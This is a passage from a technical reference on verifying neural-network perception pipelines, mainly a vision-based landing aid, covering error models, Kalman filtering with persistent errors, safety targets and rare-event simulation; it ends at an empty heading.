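The table shows how much higher for the horizontal vanishing point. It gives the chance that the point's normalized error exceeds 3 in either direction, first at the measured values and then at the four combinations of the endpoints of its two intervals. These figures were calculated for this reference, not by Balduzzi and colleagues, and assume that the errors are normally distributed.

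| Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of an error beyond 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.284 (measured) | 0.570 (measured) | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.255 | 0.370 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.313 | 0.370 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 0.255 | 0.739 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.313 | 0.739 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |

If the frames were independent, an error this large would occur on about one approach in 2,000 at the measured values and on one in 14 at the worst corner, or about 150 times as often. Nearly all of the difference comes from the standard deviation.

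An experiment with a simulated car shows the same problem in a complete system. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, studied an emergency brake that acts only when a neural network detects the obstacle ahead. They collected 181,000 detection results from 500 runs at constant speed, sorted them into bins by distance and estimated the detection probability in each bin. One model used these estimates unchanged. Another replaced each estimate with a Clopper-Pearson interval, widened to allow for changes in the detection probability within the bin. A model checker then calculated the lowest and highest probability of avoiding a collision under each model.

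As a check, Cleaveland and colleagues ran the braking system itself 500 times. It crashed 330 times, which puts the true collision probability between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence. At every bin width they tried, the range from the interval model contained the true value, while the range from the model with plain estimates did not. Without the extra widening, the interval model's range contained the true value only for narrow bins.

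Cleaveland and colleagues set the amount of widening by fitting a curve to the detection data, and the guarantee depends on their assumption that the curve captures the true variation. The Clopper-Pearson formula also treats the 181,000 results as independent, although each run supplied about 360 of them.

### Searching over the admissible error models

For the landing aid, the equivalent of the interval model is a two-loop simulation. The outer loop goes through the admissible error models, which are all combinations of means and standard deviations within the intervals. For each combination, the inner loop runs a full Monte Carlo simulation and computes an upper limit on the failure probability. The result is the highest of these limits.

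The outer loop takes a lot of computation because there are twelve parameters. Trying only the two ends of each interval gives 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, and trying five values of each parameter gives 244 million. Checking the ends is enough if the failure probability always rises or always falls as each parameter increases. This holds for the error in the table, whose chance of exceeding 3 rises with both the mean and the standard deviation throughout their intervals, so the worst case is where both are at the ends of their intervals.

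In a whole pipeline, the most dangerous bias may lie between the extremes. For example, if the software switches off its guidance when the measurements disagree too much with the filter's predictions, a large bias triggers the switch and a small one does no harm, but one in between can go undetected and still do damage. *Unified Framework for Hybrid Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainty Propagation* (2025) uses a simulated impact on a crash box, with five random inputs and two known only as intervals, to make the general point that simulating only the combinations of interval endpoints gives limits that are either correct or too narrow.

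Searching for bad combinations inside the intervals helps to find problems, but it does not produce a guarantee. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, shows why with a system that works only if both of its components work. All six tests of one component and all eight tests of the other succeed. The 90% lower limit on the system's reliability is then 0.681, the lowest value that the results do not rule out. A search that stops early might only find components with a reliability of 0.85 each, which give a system reliability of 0.7225. The results don't rule out this value either, but it is higher than the correct limit. A tester who reports it as the limit no longer has 90% confidence, because when the components' true reliabilities are 0.8 and 0.9, limits reported this way are correct at most 88.7% of the time.

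Li solves this by bounding whole regions instead of single points. The algorithm divides the parameter space into cells and, for each cell, computes a limit that holds everywhere inside it. It discards cells that cannot contain anything worse than a point it has already found, and splits the others into smaller ones. The tester can stop after any completed step and report the worst limit among the remaining cells, which is still valid but looser if the tester stops early.

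Finding a limit for a whole cell is the hard part for a simulated pipeline. One of Li's constructions would suit the landing aid. It writes each normalized error as μ + σz, where z is a standard normal random number. Once z is drawn, the error for all values of μ and σ in a cell lies in a known range. The simulator counts a run as failed if any errors in these ranges could make it fail. The share of failed runs, plus a margin for simulation error, is a limit for the whole cell. The ranges may widen over hundreds of filter steps, so the cells might have to be very small. Li tested the algorithm only on systems of one or two components, where checking each cell's corners is enough, and presents the simulation version as theory.

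Another of Li's constructions gives an upper bound on how much the probability of any event can change between two nearby error distributions. The bound is valid for the landing aid but too loose to use. To keep it below 1 in 10,000 over 540 frames, a developer would have to split the interval for the first mean alone into about 6,000 cells.

The intervals also limit each of the six errors separately, without limiting how the errors vary together. *Probability Bound Analysis for Dependence Uncertainty in Risk and Decision Models* (2026) treats this dependence as a separate uncertainty, since it can change the combined result even when the individual distributions stay the same. If six errors contribute equally to an altitude error, their combined standard deviation is √6 (about 2.4) times that of one error when they are independent, and 6 times when they are perfectly positively correlated.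 The network outputs correlations between its errors, and the simulator can use them, but the intervals do not cover mistakes in those correlations. A complete outer search would have to include the correlations, which adds 15 parameters to the twelve.

### Combining the confidence levels

The final limit can be wrong for two reasons. The test images may have been unrepresentative by chance, so that the true error model lies outside the intervals, or the simulation may have produced too few failures by chance. If these events have probabilities of at most δ₁ and δ₂, the union bound gives a probability of at most δ₁ + δ₂ that at least one of them happens, whether or not they are independent. The combined confidence level is therefore at least 1 − δ₁ − δ₂. Li proves a version with three terms: one for the test data, one for confining the search to a region of plausible parameters, and one for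 simulation error.

The inner simulations have to share δ₂, because an unlucky result in any of them could make the maximum wrong. If the overall confidence is 99%, the intervals use only 10⁻⁷ and leave nearly the whole 1% for the simulations. Split over the 4,096 corners, that gives each corner about 2.4 × 10⁻⁶. For a target failure probability of one in a million, the zero-failure rule then requires 12.9 million failure-free runs per corner, compared with 4.6 million for a single simulation. At the assumed speed of 10 microseconds per frame, the whole search would take a thousand processor cores a little over three days.

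This is a poor way to divide the 1%. Balduzzi and colleagues used a much higher confidence level for the data than the final result requires, which made the intervals much wider than necessary. Giving half of the 1% to the data would reduce the half-width for each mean from 0.029 to 0.018 and also narrow the intervals for the standard deviations. The number of runs per corner would rise only from 12.9 to 13.6 million.

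Equal shares require a fixed list of combinations, which isn't available if the search chooses each new combination based on earlier results. Li instead gives the j-th simulation a share of δ₂/(j(j + 1)), with new random draws each time. These shares never add up to more than δ₂, however long the search continues, and they shrink slowly enough to keep the number of runs manageable. With δ₂ at 1%, the thousandth simulation would need about 18 million failure-free runs to support the same one-in-a-million limit.

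## Filtering when errors persist over time

The simulations of the landing aid drew an independent error for every frame, but a real network tends to repeat its errors from one frame to the next. The amount of error a filter can remove depends on how long the errors last.

### What the filter assumes

A standard Kalman filter requires measurement errors that have zero mean and known covariance and are uncorrelated over time. The errors must also be uncorrelated with the error in the starting estimate and with the process noise (the aircraft's random departures from the motion model). They need not be Gaussian. Cima and colleagues note that the Kalman filter is optimal if they are, and is still the best linear filter if they aren't.

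If the mean error is not zero, filtering does not remove the bias. The filter's stated uncertainty covers only the random part of the error, so it narrows around a wrong value. Balduzzi and colleagues treat the zero mean as established, but their own intervals exclude zero for four of the six network outputs. They attribute most of the bias to runways absent from the training data. During an approach to such a runway, that runway's bias persists throughout and may be well above the average over all runways.

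A wrong covariance gives each measurement the wrong weight. If the stated standard deviation is half the true one, the filter follows the noise too closely and underestimates its own error.

Correlation does its damage in the update step, which treats the prediction and the measurement as independent. With prediction variance P, measurement variance R and covariance C between their errors, the variance of the new estimate is

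(1 − K)²P + K²R + 2K(1 − K)C,

and the standard filter sets C to zero. Take again a predicted altitude with a standard deviation of 4 metres and a measured one with 8 metres, so that K = 0.2 and the filter reports 3.6 metres. If the two errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true figure is 4.2 metres. The update has made the estimate worse than the prediction alone, while the filter reports an improvement. Persistent network errors create this situation, because the prediction is built from earlier frames and contains their errors. A gust that both moves the aircraft and blurs the image can do the same through the process noise.

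### Isolated failures and weak regions

Whether one bad frame makes the next more likely to be bad depends on the cause. Cima and colleagues distinguish two cases. In the first, the network has an isolated discontinuity, where it gives a wrong output for a particular image but changing a single pixel would correct it. The next frame differs by far more than a pixel, so its error should be unrelated. In the second, the aircraft is in a region of the input space where training data were scarce or the task is harder. The next frame is in the same region, so a run of bad frames follows.

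They link the second case to epistemic uncertainty (uncertainty from lack of knowledge) and say that developers should reduce it as far as possible. More data can fill a gap in the training set, but it can't restore detail that haze hides for an entire approach. They recommend checking the mean error on subsets of the operating space, because an average over all inputs can hide regions where performance is poor. If a systematic error appears, the developer should correct the training data or, failing that, identify the region and handle it separately. It makes sense to test whether the remaining errors average zero only after this has been done.

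The landing aid's tracker drops a runway after a set number of missed detections in a row, so it is very sensitive to runs of bad frames. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate that if the detector misses 10% of frames independently, a limit of ten misses gives a 1.6 in 10 million chance of losing the runway during five minutes. If the detector still missed 10% of frames overall but half of all misses were followed by another (an invented figure), the chance would rise to about 16%, a million times higher.

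### How long the errors last

To measure persistence, Balduzzi and colleagues compare the error at each frame with the error t frames later. The autocorrelation ρ(t) is 1 at t = 0 and falls towards zero as the errors become unrelated. Adding it up gives the integrated autocorrelation time,

τ = 1 + 2 · (ρ(1) + ρ(2) + … + ρ(M)),

measured in frames. The cutoff M keeps out the noisy estimates at long separations; they typically choose the smallest M that is at least five times the resulting τ. For N frames with N much larger than τ, the variance of the mean error is about σ²τ/N, so the frames count as N/τ independent ones.

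The table gives their results in seconds. The averages come from approaches in the training set, without simulated images, and do not include the threshold distance. The other columns show two individual approaches.

| Network output | Average over training approaches | Valkaria (training) | Buochs (validation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanishing point, horizontal | 3.09 | 0.56 | 2.43 |
| Vanishing point, vertical | 3.52 | 1.15 | 1.16 |
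| Inclination angle | 3.36 | 1.56 | 6.00 |
| Left-right angle | 3.00 | 1.26 | 0.60 |
| Bisector angle | 2.72 | 1.57 | 2.54 |
| Threshold distance | – | 1.28 | 2.00 |

The averages of 2.7 to 3.5 seconds may be too low for new runways, because they come from approaches the network was trained on. The argument about weak regions suggests that errors last longer on approaches it has not learned from. The evidence from the Buochs approach is inconclusive. Its inclination errors last 6 seconds and its left-right errors only 0.6 seconds, but at a persistence of 6 seconds, an approach of about 90 seconds contains only about 15 independent samples, too few for a precise estimate.

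The formula also subtracts each series' mean before comparing frames. An error that stays constant throughout an approach therefore doesn't appear in the table, even though no filter can average it away. A complete error model needs a separate bias term for each approach or runway, in addition to the errors that fade within seconds.

### How many independent samples there are

If errors persist for 3 seconds, or 18 frames at 6 frames per second, then 30 seconds of flight give 180 frames but only about 10 independent samples. Averaging them reduces the random error about 3-fold (√10), whereas averaging 180 independent frames would reduce it about 13-fold (√180). A filter that assumes independence would therefore understate the random error of this average by a factor of about 4.

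The same correction applies to the test data. A million consecutive frames count as about 55,000 independent ones, which increases the interval's half-width for each mean error from 0.029 to about 0.12. For the horizontal vanishing point, the interval for the mean grows from 0.255–0.313 to about 0.16–0.41. Restoring the original precision would take 18 million frames, or more than 800 hours of flight with a runway in view, compared with 46 hours for the original million.

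If the correlation decays exponentially, annotators can label just every 18th frame of the original million, and the half-width rises only from 0.12 to about 0.14.

This way of counting is right for averages but not for rare events. Dunik and Orejas (2024), in *Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring*, examine false alarms in satellite navigation, where the permitted probability is 4 in a million per 15 seconds for vertical position. If errors were independent, each sample, taken once a second, would be allowed a fifteenth of that. Measurement errors in satellite navigation often persist for about 100 seconds, so it is common to treat the whole 15 seconds as a single sample and allow it the full probability. Dunik and Orejas find that the correct allowance is about 5 times the independent figure, not 15.

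The 15 seconds therefore behave like about three independent chances of a false alarm. Even a slowly varying error fluctuates slightly between samples, and a small fluctuation can push it over a high threshold. By the same reasoning, a 540-frame approach has between 30 and 540 independent chances of a gross error, depending on the threshold. Dividing the number of frames by 18 gives only the lower figure and would understate the risk.

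### Including persistence in the model

The simplest change to the simulation is to draw each error partly from the previous one. A first-order autoregressive model does this with

eₙ = φ · eₙ₋₁ + σ√(1 − φ²) · wₙ,

where wₙ is a fresh standard normal number. The factor φ sets the persistence, and the square root keeps the overall standard deviation at σ. An integrated time of 18 frames corresponds to φ = 0.895, so each error keeps about 90% of the last one. The extra computing cost is negligible, and the effect is large. Averaging 12 independent frames reduces the standard deviation to 29% of its original value, but with these persistent errors it only falls to 82%.

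The filter can use the same model by adding the persistent error to the quantities it estimates, which is the standard method described in *Tight Bounds for Uncertain Time-Correlated Errors with Gauss-Markov Structure* (García Crespillo, Joerger and Langel, 2020). Each measurement is then the true position plus a slowly changing error plus independent noise. In the paper's example, a vehicle moves along a line at constant speed, and the filter estimates its starting position, its speed and the sensor's current error. The filter can separate error from position only if they change differently over time. If a camera is the only sensor, the filter cannot distinguish a constant altitude error from a different altitude. Including such an error in the model at least keeps the stated uncertainty wide.

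A cruder remedy is to inflate the measurement covariance. In a long average, errors with variance σ² that persist for 18 frames have the same effect as independent errors with variance 18σ², so the developer can multiply the stated variance by 18. This keeps the filter from underestimating its error, but it also lowers the weight K, so the filter responds more slowly when the aircraft departs from the motion model.

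Uniform inflation penalizes frames on which the network is accurate. Nagami and Schwager (2024), in *State Estimation and Belief Space Planning Under Epistemic Uncertainty*, proposed an epistemic Kalman filter that recalculates the measurement covariance at every step. It uses a second network that does the reverse of perception and generates the image a camera should see from a given pose. The filter works as follows:

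1. Draw several poses from the filter's prediction and generate an image for each.
2. Run the perception network on these images and measure how far its outputs lie from the predicted pose.
3. Do the same for the real image, and average the two results (as squared deviations) to get the measurement covariance.

Where training data are scarce, both networks tend to be inaccurate, so converting a pose to an image and back gives large deviations. The method therefore gives less weight to measurements in these regions. But the filter treats successive errors as independent, so a run of similar errors can still bias the estimate. Nagami and Schwager tested the method only in a drone-racing simulator.

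### Bounds from satellite navigation

Satellite navigation engineers have long had to guarantee error limits without knowing the exact error distribution. Their main tool is Gaussian overbounding, which replaces the real distribution with a zero-mean bell curve wide enough that errors beyond any given size are at least as likely as under the real distribution. If the real errors are independent and their distributions are symmetric with a single peak, the bound also holds for weighted sums of errors, and so for a calculated position. For biased errors, engineers can use a pair of shifted bell curves, one for each side. The limits that Dunik and Orejas describe also add the largest permitted bias as a fixed amount, rather than assuming it averages out.

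For the landing aid, the tails are the hard part because the overbound has to hold for the rarest errors, where the normal distribution fitted worst and data are scarcest.

Ordinary overbounding also fails for Kalman filters because, as García Crespillo and colleagues explain, it suits positions calculated from a single set of measurements and ignores correlation over time. They instead use the error's power spectrum, which shows how much of its variance comes from slow and from fast fluctuations. If the assumed spectrum is at least as high as the real one at every frequency, the variance calculated by any linear filter is at least the true variance. The 18-fold inflation meets this condition for a first-order autoregressive error, but it is very loose because it matches the real spectrum only at the lowest frequencies.

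Their main result is for errors whose persistence is known only within a range. Assuming the longest possible persistence may seem safe, but it puts too little of the variance into fast fluctuations. If the time constant (the time in which the correlation falls to 37%) lies between T₁ and T₂, the tightest safe model of this type has

time constant √(T₁T₂) and variance σ² · √(T₂/T₁).

For a time constant between 10 and 100 seconds, the filter uses a value of about 32 seconds and a variance 3.2 times as large. In a simulation with a true time constant of 50 seconds, the filter's computed uncertainty stayed above the true error throughout.

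The time constant is about half the integrated autocorrelation time. The landing aid's individual approaches had integrated times of roughly 0.6 to 6 seconds, which suggests time constants of 0.3 to 3 seconds. The formula gives a time constant of about 0.95 seconds and a standard deviation 1.8 times as large, a much smaller increase than inflating the variance 18-fold. But two approaches are far too few to establish the range. The landing aid's filter is also only approximately linear, and the result does not cover bias.

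### Integrity limits for vision-based landing

Recent work by Valentin and colleagues adapts another satellite navigation technique to cameras. A satellite receiver with more signals than it needs can check whether the signals agree, and the camera system does the same with points on the runway. After calculating the aircraft's pose, it projects the known runway points back into the image and compares them with the network's estimates. In one example, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No pose fits that point together with the others, so the mismatch reveals the error.

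A fault can still pass this test. *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation* therefore calculates a protection level, a limit that the pose error exceeds only with a specified small probability even if there is an undetected fault. For each pose component it has the form

protection level = g · λ + k · σ.

Here σ is the component's standard deviation due to ordinary noise, and k is the multiple of σ needed for the chosen probability. The factor g is the largest pose error a fault can cause per unit of visible mismatch, and λ is the largest mismatch the test might plausibly miss.

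One simulation placed the camera 1 kilometre from a runway 50 metres wide, with one pixel of noise and a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000. Using the runway's four corners gave a protection level of more than 400 metres along the flight path, and using 20 points reduced it to about 32 metres. Four corners supply eight image coordinates for six unknowns, which leaves little redundancy for detecting a fault. If another sensor supplies the aircraft's orientation, the limits on its position shrink roughly tenfold.

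These protection levels are proportional to the noise, so if the network's stated uncertainties are too small by some factor, the protection levels are too small by the same factor. The calculation also assumes a fault probability of 1 in 10,000 for each point, because there are no fault statistics for such networks. It treats each image separately, which avoids averaging correlated errors, but a risk of 1 in 100,000 per image could add up to about 1 in 185 over a 540-image approach.

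### Testing the filter's stated uncertainty

Whichever remedy the developer chooses, the filter's stated uncertainty has to match its actual errors. When the true pose x is known, as in simulation, the developer can calculate the normalized estimation error squared,

(x − x̂)ᵀ P⁻¹ (x − x̂),

where x̂ is the filter's estimate and P its stated covariance. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance again, now for the filter's output. For a six-component pose and a correct filter with Gaussian errors, it averages 6. Over 100 independent simulated approaches, each sampled at the same moment, the average should fall between 5.3 and 6.7 in 95% of tests. Using all 540 frames of one approach as if they were separate tests would be wrong, because even a correct filter's errors persist.

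The true pose is usually unknown in flight, so tests of the filter use the innovation instead, which is the difference between each measurement and the filter's prediction of it. For each measured quantity, the squared innovation divided by its predicted variance should average 1, and successive innovations should be uncorrelated.

The next table, also calculated for this reference, shows how these tests respond in a filter that tracks a single, slowly drifting quantity. The filter gives each measurement a weight of K = 0.2, except in the last row, where inflation lowers it to 0.05.

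| Measurement errors | Squared estimation error, actual ÷ stated | Squared innovation, actual ÷ expected | Correlation of successive innovations |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the filter assumes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| With a constant bias of one standard deviation | 6.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Persisting for 18 frames | 3.8 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Persisting for 18 frames, stated variance inflated 18-fold | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.89 |

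A constant bias makes the squared error six times the filter's stated value, but neither innovation test detects it because the prediction has the same bias as the measurement. Persistent errors are even more misleading because they make the innovations smaller than expected. The measurements then look more accurate than their stated uncertainty implies, while the true squared error is 3.8 times the stated value. Reducing the stated variance in response would make the overconfidence worse. The correlation of 0.73 between successive innovations reveals the problem. With inflation, the stated uncertainty is slightly too large, but both innovation tests still fail.

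Innovations can serve as an alarm during flight, but they can't replace a comparison with the true pose. Nagami and Schwager made such a comparison over 1,000 simulated runs for each test condition, checking the filter's average stated variance, summed over all components, against its mean squared error. The two agreed better for their filter than for one that used the network's own uncertainty estimates, mainly when the drone started in a weak region. But a sum over components can hide overconfidence in one direction behind excess caution in another, and theirs mixes positions, angles and speeds. The normalized error is a stricter test because it scales each component by its stated uncertainty and accounts for correlations between components.

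## Safety targets and the simulation of rare failures

The calculations so far start with the network's errors and derive the error in the final output. Aircraft certification works in the opposite direction. Engineers first decide how often a failure may happen, then divide that allowance among the parts of the system, and then work out how accurate the network has to be.

### From a safety objective to a miss rate

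*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) derives such a requirement for a system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a No Entry sign. A neural network searches each camera image for the sign, and conventional software raises the alert once the network has found one in enough images. The system can also brake the aircraft automatically, but Pai leaves that function out.

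The allowed probability of a failure depends on its severity. Pilots still watch for signs themselves, so a missing alert counts as a minor failure, for which aviation guidance allows a probability of 10⁻³ per flight hour. This allowance is divided up using a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine into a system failure. Pai uses an earlier assessment that allowed missed signs a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. An aircraft passes two such signs per flight on average, so the allowed probability of missing a sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴ per encounter.

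The next step converts this figure into a requirement on single images. Taxiing speed, braking distance and the pilot's reaction time leave room for 12 images per sign. The software confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them, so seven misses cause a failure. If the network misses the sign in each image with probability m, independently of the other images, the failure probability is

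P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) · mⁱ · (1 − m)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when m is about 0.124. Pai sets the limit at 0.1 to leave a margin, and the formula then gives 5 × 10⁻⁵. The earlier assessment had used an approximate formula and accepted a miss rate of 0.19 with five detections out of 12. By the exact formula, that combination fails with probability 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the allowance.

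Finally, by Hoeffding's inequality, the developer needs 26,393 independent test images for a tolerance of 0.012 (half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124) and a 1 in 1,000 chance of error.

A limit of one failure in 5,000 encounters thus requires a detection rate of only 90% per image. Voting across the 12 images makes this possible, but only if misses are independent. Pai acknowledges that they are not, since all 12 images show the same sign within a few seconds. Suppose, with invented figures, that the network misses 9.5% of images of ordinary signs but 60% of images of faded ones, and that one sign in a hundred is faded. The average miss rate is still 10%, but the system now fails on two thirds of the faded signs. That is 6.7 failures per 1,000 encounters, 33 times the limit.

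Pai answers that the independence assumption serves only to set the requirements, which the developer must then verify on real, correlated image sequences. This works because his requirements include a limit per encounter as well as a limit per image, and a network could pass the per-image test but fail the per-encounter test. The per-encounter test is also larger. By the zero-failure rule, it takes about 34,500 independent encounters of 12 images each at the same 99.9% confidence.

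### Judging an uncertainty estimate by its effect

A miss rate affects the alert fairly directly, whereas a stated uncertainty has an effect only through the software that uses it. The landing aid's network produced uncertainties that were too large by a factor of up to 2, and how much harm that does depends on the filter.

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, therefore derive the requirement on a module's uncertainty from the requirement on the whole system. Let C be the cost of the final output, c the highest acceptable cost and α the permitted probability of exceeding it. Let l be the module's calibration error, the mismatch between its stated confidence and its actual accuracy, sorted into bins. The requirement is

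Σ P(C > c | l) · P(l) < α, summed over the bins.

The first factor describes how well the later software copes with a given calibration error, and the developer measures it in tests. The second factor describes the module. Suppose, for illustration, that the output is bad in 2% of cases when the calibration error is small and in 40% when it is large, and that α is 5%. Large calibration errors may then occur in at most 8% of cases. If improving the later software lowers the 40% to 10%, they may occur in up to 37%.

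Deglurkar and colleagues applied this to a Boeing system that warns a landing crew about vehicles on the runway. A neural network detects objects and gives each detection a confidence score. A tracker combines the detections over time into a probability that the object exists. The researchers compared three trackers that use the scores and counted how often this probability was off by more than 0.4. The share of such errors rose with the detector's calibration error for all three, and most steeply for a naive tracker that treats each score as accurate. The other two, which use the mean and variance of recent scores, largely compensated for a poorly calibrated detector. A better tracker may therefore make it unnecessary to calibrate the detector separately.

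But using the scores did not always make the system more robust. When the team varied the images' brightness, a fourth tracker that ignores the scores kept its miss rate below 45% over 93% of the brightness range. The best of the other three did so over 82% of the range, and the naive one over only 22%. On unaltered images, the best of the three missed slightly fewer objects than the fourth (20.4% against 21.7%) but raised more false alarms. Deglurkar and colleagues suggest that a change in brightness corrupts the detections themselves, which no tracker can repair. Their runway data came from 12 landing scenarios, enough to compare designs but far too few to measure the rate of a rare failure.

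### Why plain simulation becomes expensive

The relative error of plain Monte Carlo simulation is about 1/√(nf), where n is the number of runs and f is the probability of failure per run. Estimating f = 10⁻⁷ with a relative error of 10% therefore takes about 10⁹ runs, of which only about 100 fail.

At the speed assumed earlier for the landing aid, 10 microseconds per frame, a thousand processor cores would finish a billion approaches in an hour and a half. Repeating this for all 4,096 corners of the error model would take more than eight months. If the simulator also had to generate images and took 90 seconds per approach, a billion approaches for just one corner would use about 2,850 years of processor time.

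Rare-event methods direct more of the simulation runs towards failure, then correct the estimate for this. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes a family of these methods, of which importance sampling and subset simulation are the best known.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws runs from a different distribution q, under which failures are common, and gives each failure a weight to correct for the change. As before, p is the input distribution and S(x) > t marks a failed run. The estimate from n runs is

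f̂ = (1/n) · Σ w(xᵢ) · 1[S(xᵢ) > t], with w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where 1[…] equals 1 for a failed run and 0 otherwise. A failure that q produces a million times more often than p counts as a millionth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average for any q that can produce every failure that p can.

Suppose that a run fails when a single normally distributed error exceeds 5.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷. Let q be the same distribution with its mean moved to 5.2, so that about half of the runs drawn from q fail. The weight of an error z is e^(13.52 − 5.2z), so a failure at exactly 5.2 counts as 1.3 millionths of a failure and one at 6 as 0.02 millionths. With these weights, about 600 runs give the same precision as a billion runs of plain simulation.

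The reduction is this large because the example has only one random number and the location of the failures is known. In a real pipeline, the engineer has to find a suitable q. Adaptive methods do this in rounds. They simulate a batch of runs, fit a new distribution to the most dangerous ones, and draw the next batch from it.

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018), O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues used an adaptive method of this kind to test a complete self-driving system, including its neural networks, on a simulated highway. They took the distribution of other drivers' behaviour from recorded traffic, and the sampler shifted it towards behaviour that led to near-collisions. This was 2 to 20 times faster than plain simulation, a useful gain but much smaller than the one in the example above. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of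 Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that engineers also use importance sampling for aircraft collision avoidance, and that recent work has tried to make it practical for long simulations.

Long simulations are difficult because the weights multiply from frame to frame. Suppose the sampler shifts the error in all 540 frames of an approach by 0.2 standard deviations, but the failure depends on a few other random numbers. The shifts then only add noise to the weights, which multiplies the number of runs needed by e^(540 × 0.04), or more than 2 billion.

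It is more dangerous if q gives almost no probability to one of the failure modes. Suppose that the run in the example also fails when the error is below −4.5. This has a probability of 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so the true failure probability is 35 times higher than before. But a bell curve centred on 5.2 almost never produces an error of −4.5. The 600 runs would again give 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ with an apparent precision of 10%, and the results would contain no sign of the second mode. The estimate is still correct on average, but only because an extremely rare run would have an enormous weight.

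Mixing in some runs from p keeps the weights small, but the mixture may still produce an undiscovered failure mode less often than p does, because any distribution that produces some runs more often than p must produce others less often. A guarantee that assumes nothing about where the failures lie therefore needs at least as many runs as the zero-failure rule requires. Importance sampling can use fewer runs only if the engineer has some other reason to believe that q covers all the important failures.

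### Splitting a rare failure into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting leaves the distribution alone and instead copies the runs that come closest to failing. It needs a score for how close a run has come, such as the largest glide-slope error so far, and a series of levels that ends at the failure limit. The failure probability is then a product,

f = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_K,

where r₁ is the chance of reaching the first level and each later factor is the chance of reaching the next level from the one before. Seven stages with a probability of 0.1 each give 10⁻⁷. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) sets out a version with fixed levels, which for the landing aid would work like this:

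1. Simulate M approaches, and save the complete state of the simulator whenever one first reaches level 1. The share that gets there is the estimate of r₁.
2. Start M new runs from randomly selected saved states, with fresh random errors from that moment on. The share that reaches level 2 is the estimate of r₂.
3. Continue up to the last level and multiply the shares.

The saved state has to include the aircraft's pose, the filter's estimate and covariance, and the current value of any persistent error.

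With M runs per stage, each share has a relative variance of 9/M, and the variances of the seven shares add up to 63/M. A precision of 10% therefore requires 6,300 runs per stage, or about 44,000 in all. The true number is higher because runs that start from the same saved state resemble each other.

*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that efficiency depends strongly on the choice of levels. If one stage had a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.1, only about six of its 6,300 runs would survive, and all later runs would descend from those six. Adaptive versions avoid this by setting each level during the simulation, based on the scores of the current runs. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025) uses this approach to price financial contracts that rarely pay out.

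Splitting can only vary what is still random after a run is copied. If the simulator draws a constant bias for a runway at the start, every copy has the same bias. Subset simulation uses the same product of probabilities but can change the whole run. It takes a surviving run, makes small random changes to all its random numbers, including the bias, and simulates it again from the beginning. It keeps the changed run only if the score is still above the current level, with an acceptance rule that preserves the original input distribution.

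Both methods can miss a failure mode if the score does not rise as the failure gets closer. For example, during a landing approach, the landing aid's tracker may be one missed frame from losing the runway while the glide-slope error is still tiny. A score based on that error would rank the approach near the bottom, and the method would use its runs on copies of other approaches. Similarly, *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) reports that earlier methods for constructing the score automatically were ineffective when a failure was rare because of its timing, and proposes a score that accounts for the simulator's timers.

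As with importance sampling, a single result doesn't show whether the calculation missed a failure mode. Repeating the calculation with different scores and starting points makes finding a second mode more likely. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* combines subset simulation with adaptive importance sampling to find several separate failure regions. Such a search makes the estimate more credible, but it can't prove that the list of failure modes is complete.

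### Beyond the largest error in the test data

Even if the sampler finds every failure mode, its estimate applies only to the assumed error model. In the example, 600 runs were enough to estimate the chance of an error beyond 5.2 standard deviations. But the landing aid had only about 12,000 validation images, and if its errors were normally distributed, the expected number beyond that point would be 0.001. That is too few images to show whether the normal distribution is accurate that far into the tail.

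Engineers who don't trust the normal distribution can fit a separate curve to the largest errors. Extreme value theory suggests the generalized Pareto distribution, which for errors above a high threshold u gives

P(error > x) = P(error > u) · (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ).

The scale β sets the typical size of the excess over u, and the shape ξ determines how quickly the tail decays. A negative ξ means that errors have a maximum, a ξ of zero gives an exponential tail, and a positive ξ gives a heavier one.

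The following table shows how much the choice of model matters. All five models put about 0.135% of errors above 3 standard deviations, or about 16 of the 12,000 images. The Pareto curves also have the same average excess above that threshold as the normal distribution.

| Assumed tail | Chance of an error above 5.2 |
|---|---|
| Normal | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Normal, but with errors three times as large on 1 image in 10,000 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
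| Pareto, ξ = −0.1 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Pareto, ξ = 0 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Pareto, ξ = 0.2 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The answers differ by a factor of about 1,000, and we can't tell from the data which is right. With 16 large errors, the standard error of ξ is about 0.25, so all three Pareto curves are plausible. The second model would produce about one unusual image in the whole data set. Compared with a factor of 1,000, it hardly matters whether a simulation is precise to 10% or 30%.

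One remedy is to design the pipeline so that no single extreme error can cause a failure. For example, a filter can reject measurements that are too far from its prediction, so that a failure requires several moderately large errors together. Tests can measure how common such errors are, but how often they coincide remains uncertain. This was also the weakest part of the calculation for the No Entry signs.

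### Rules and standards in 2026

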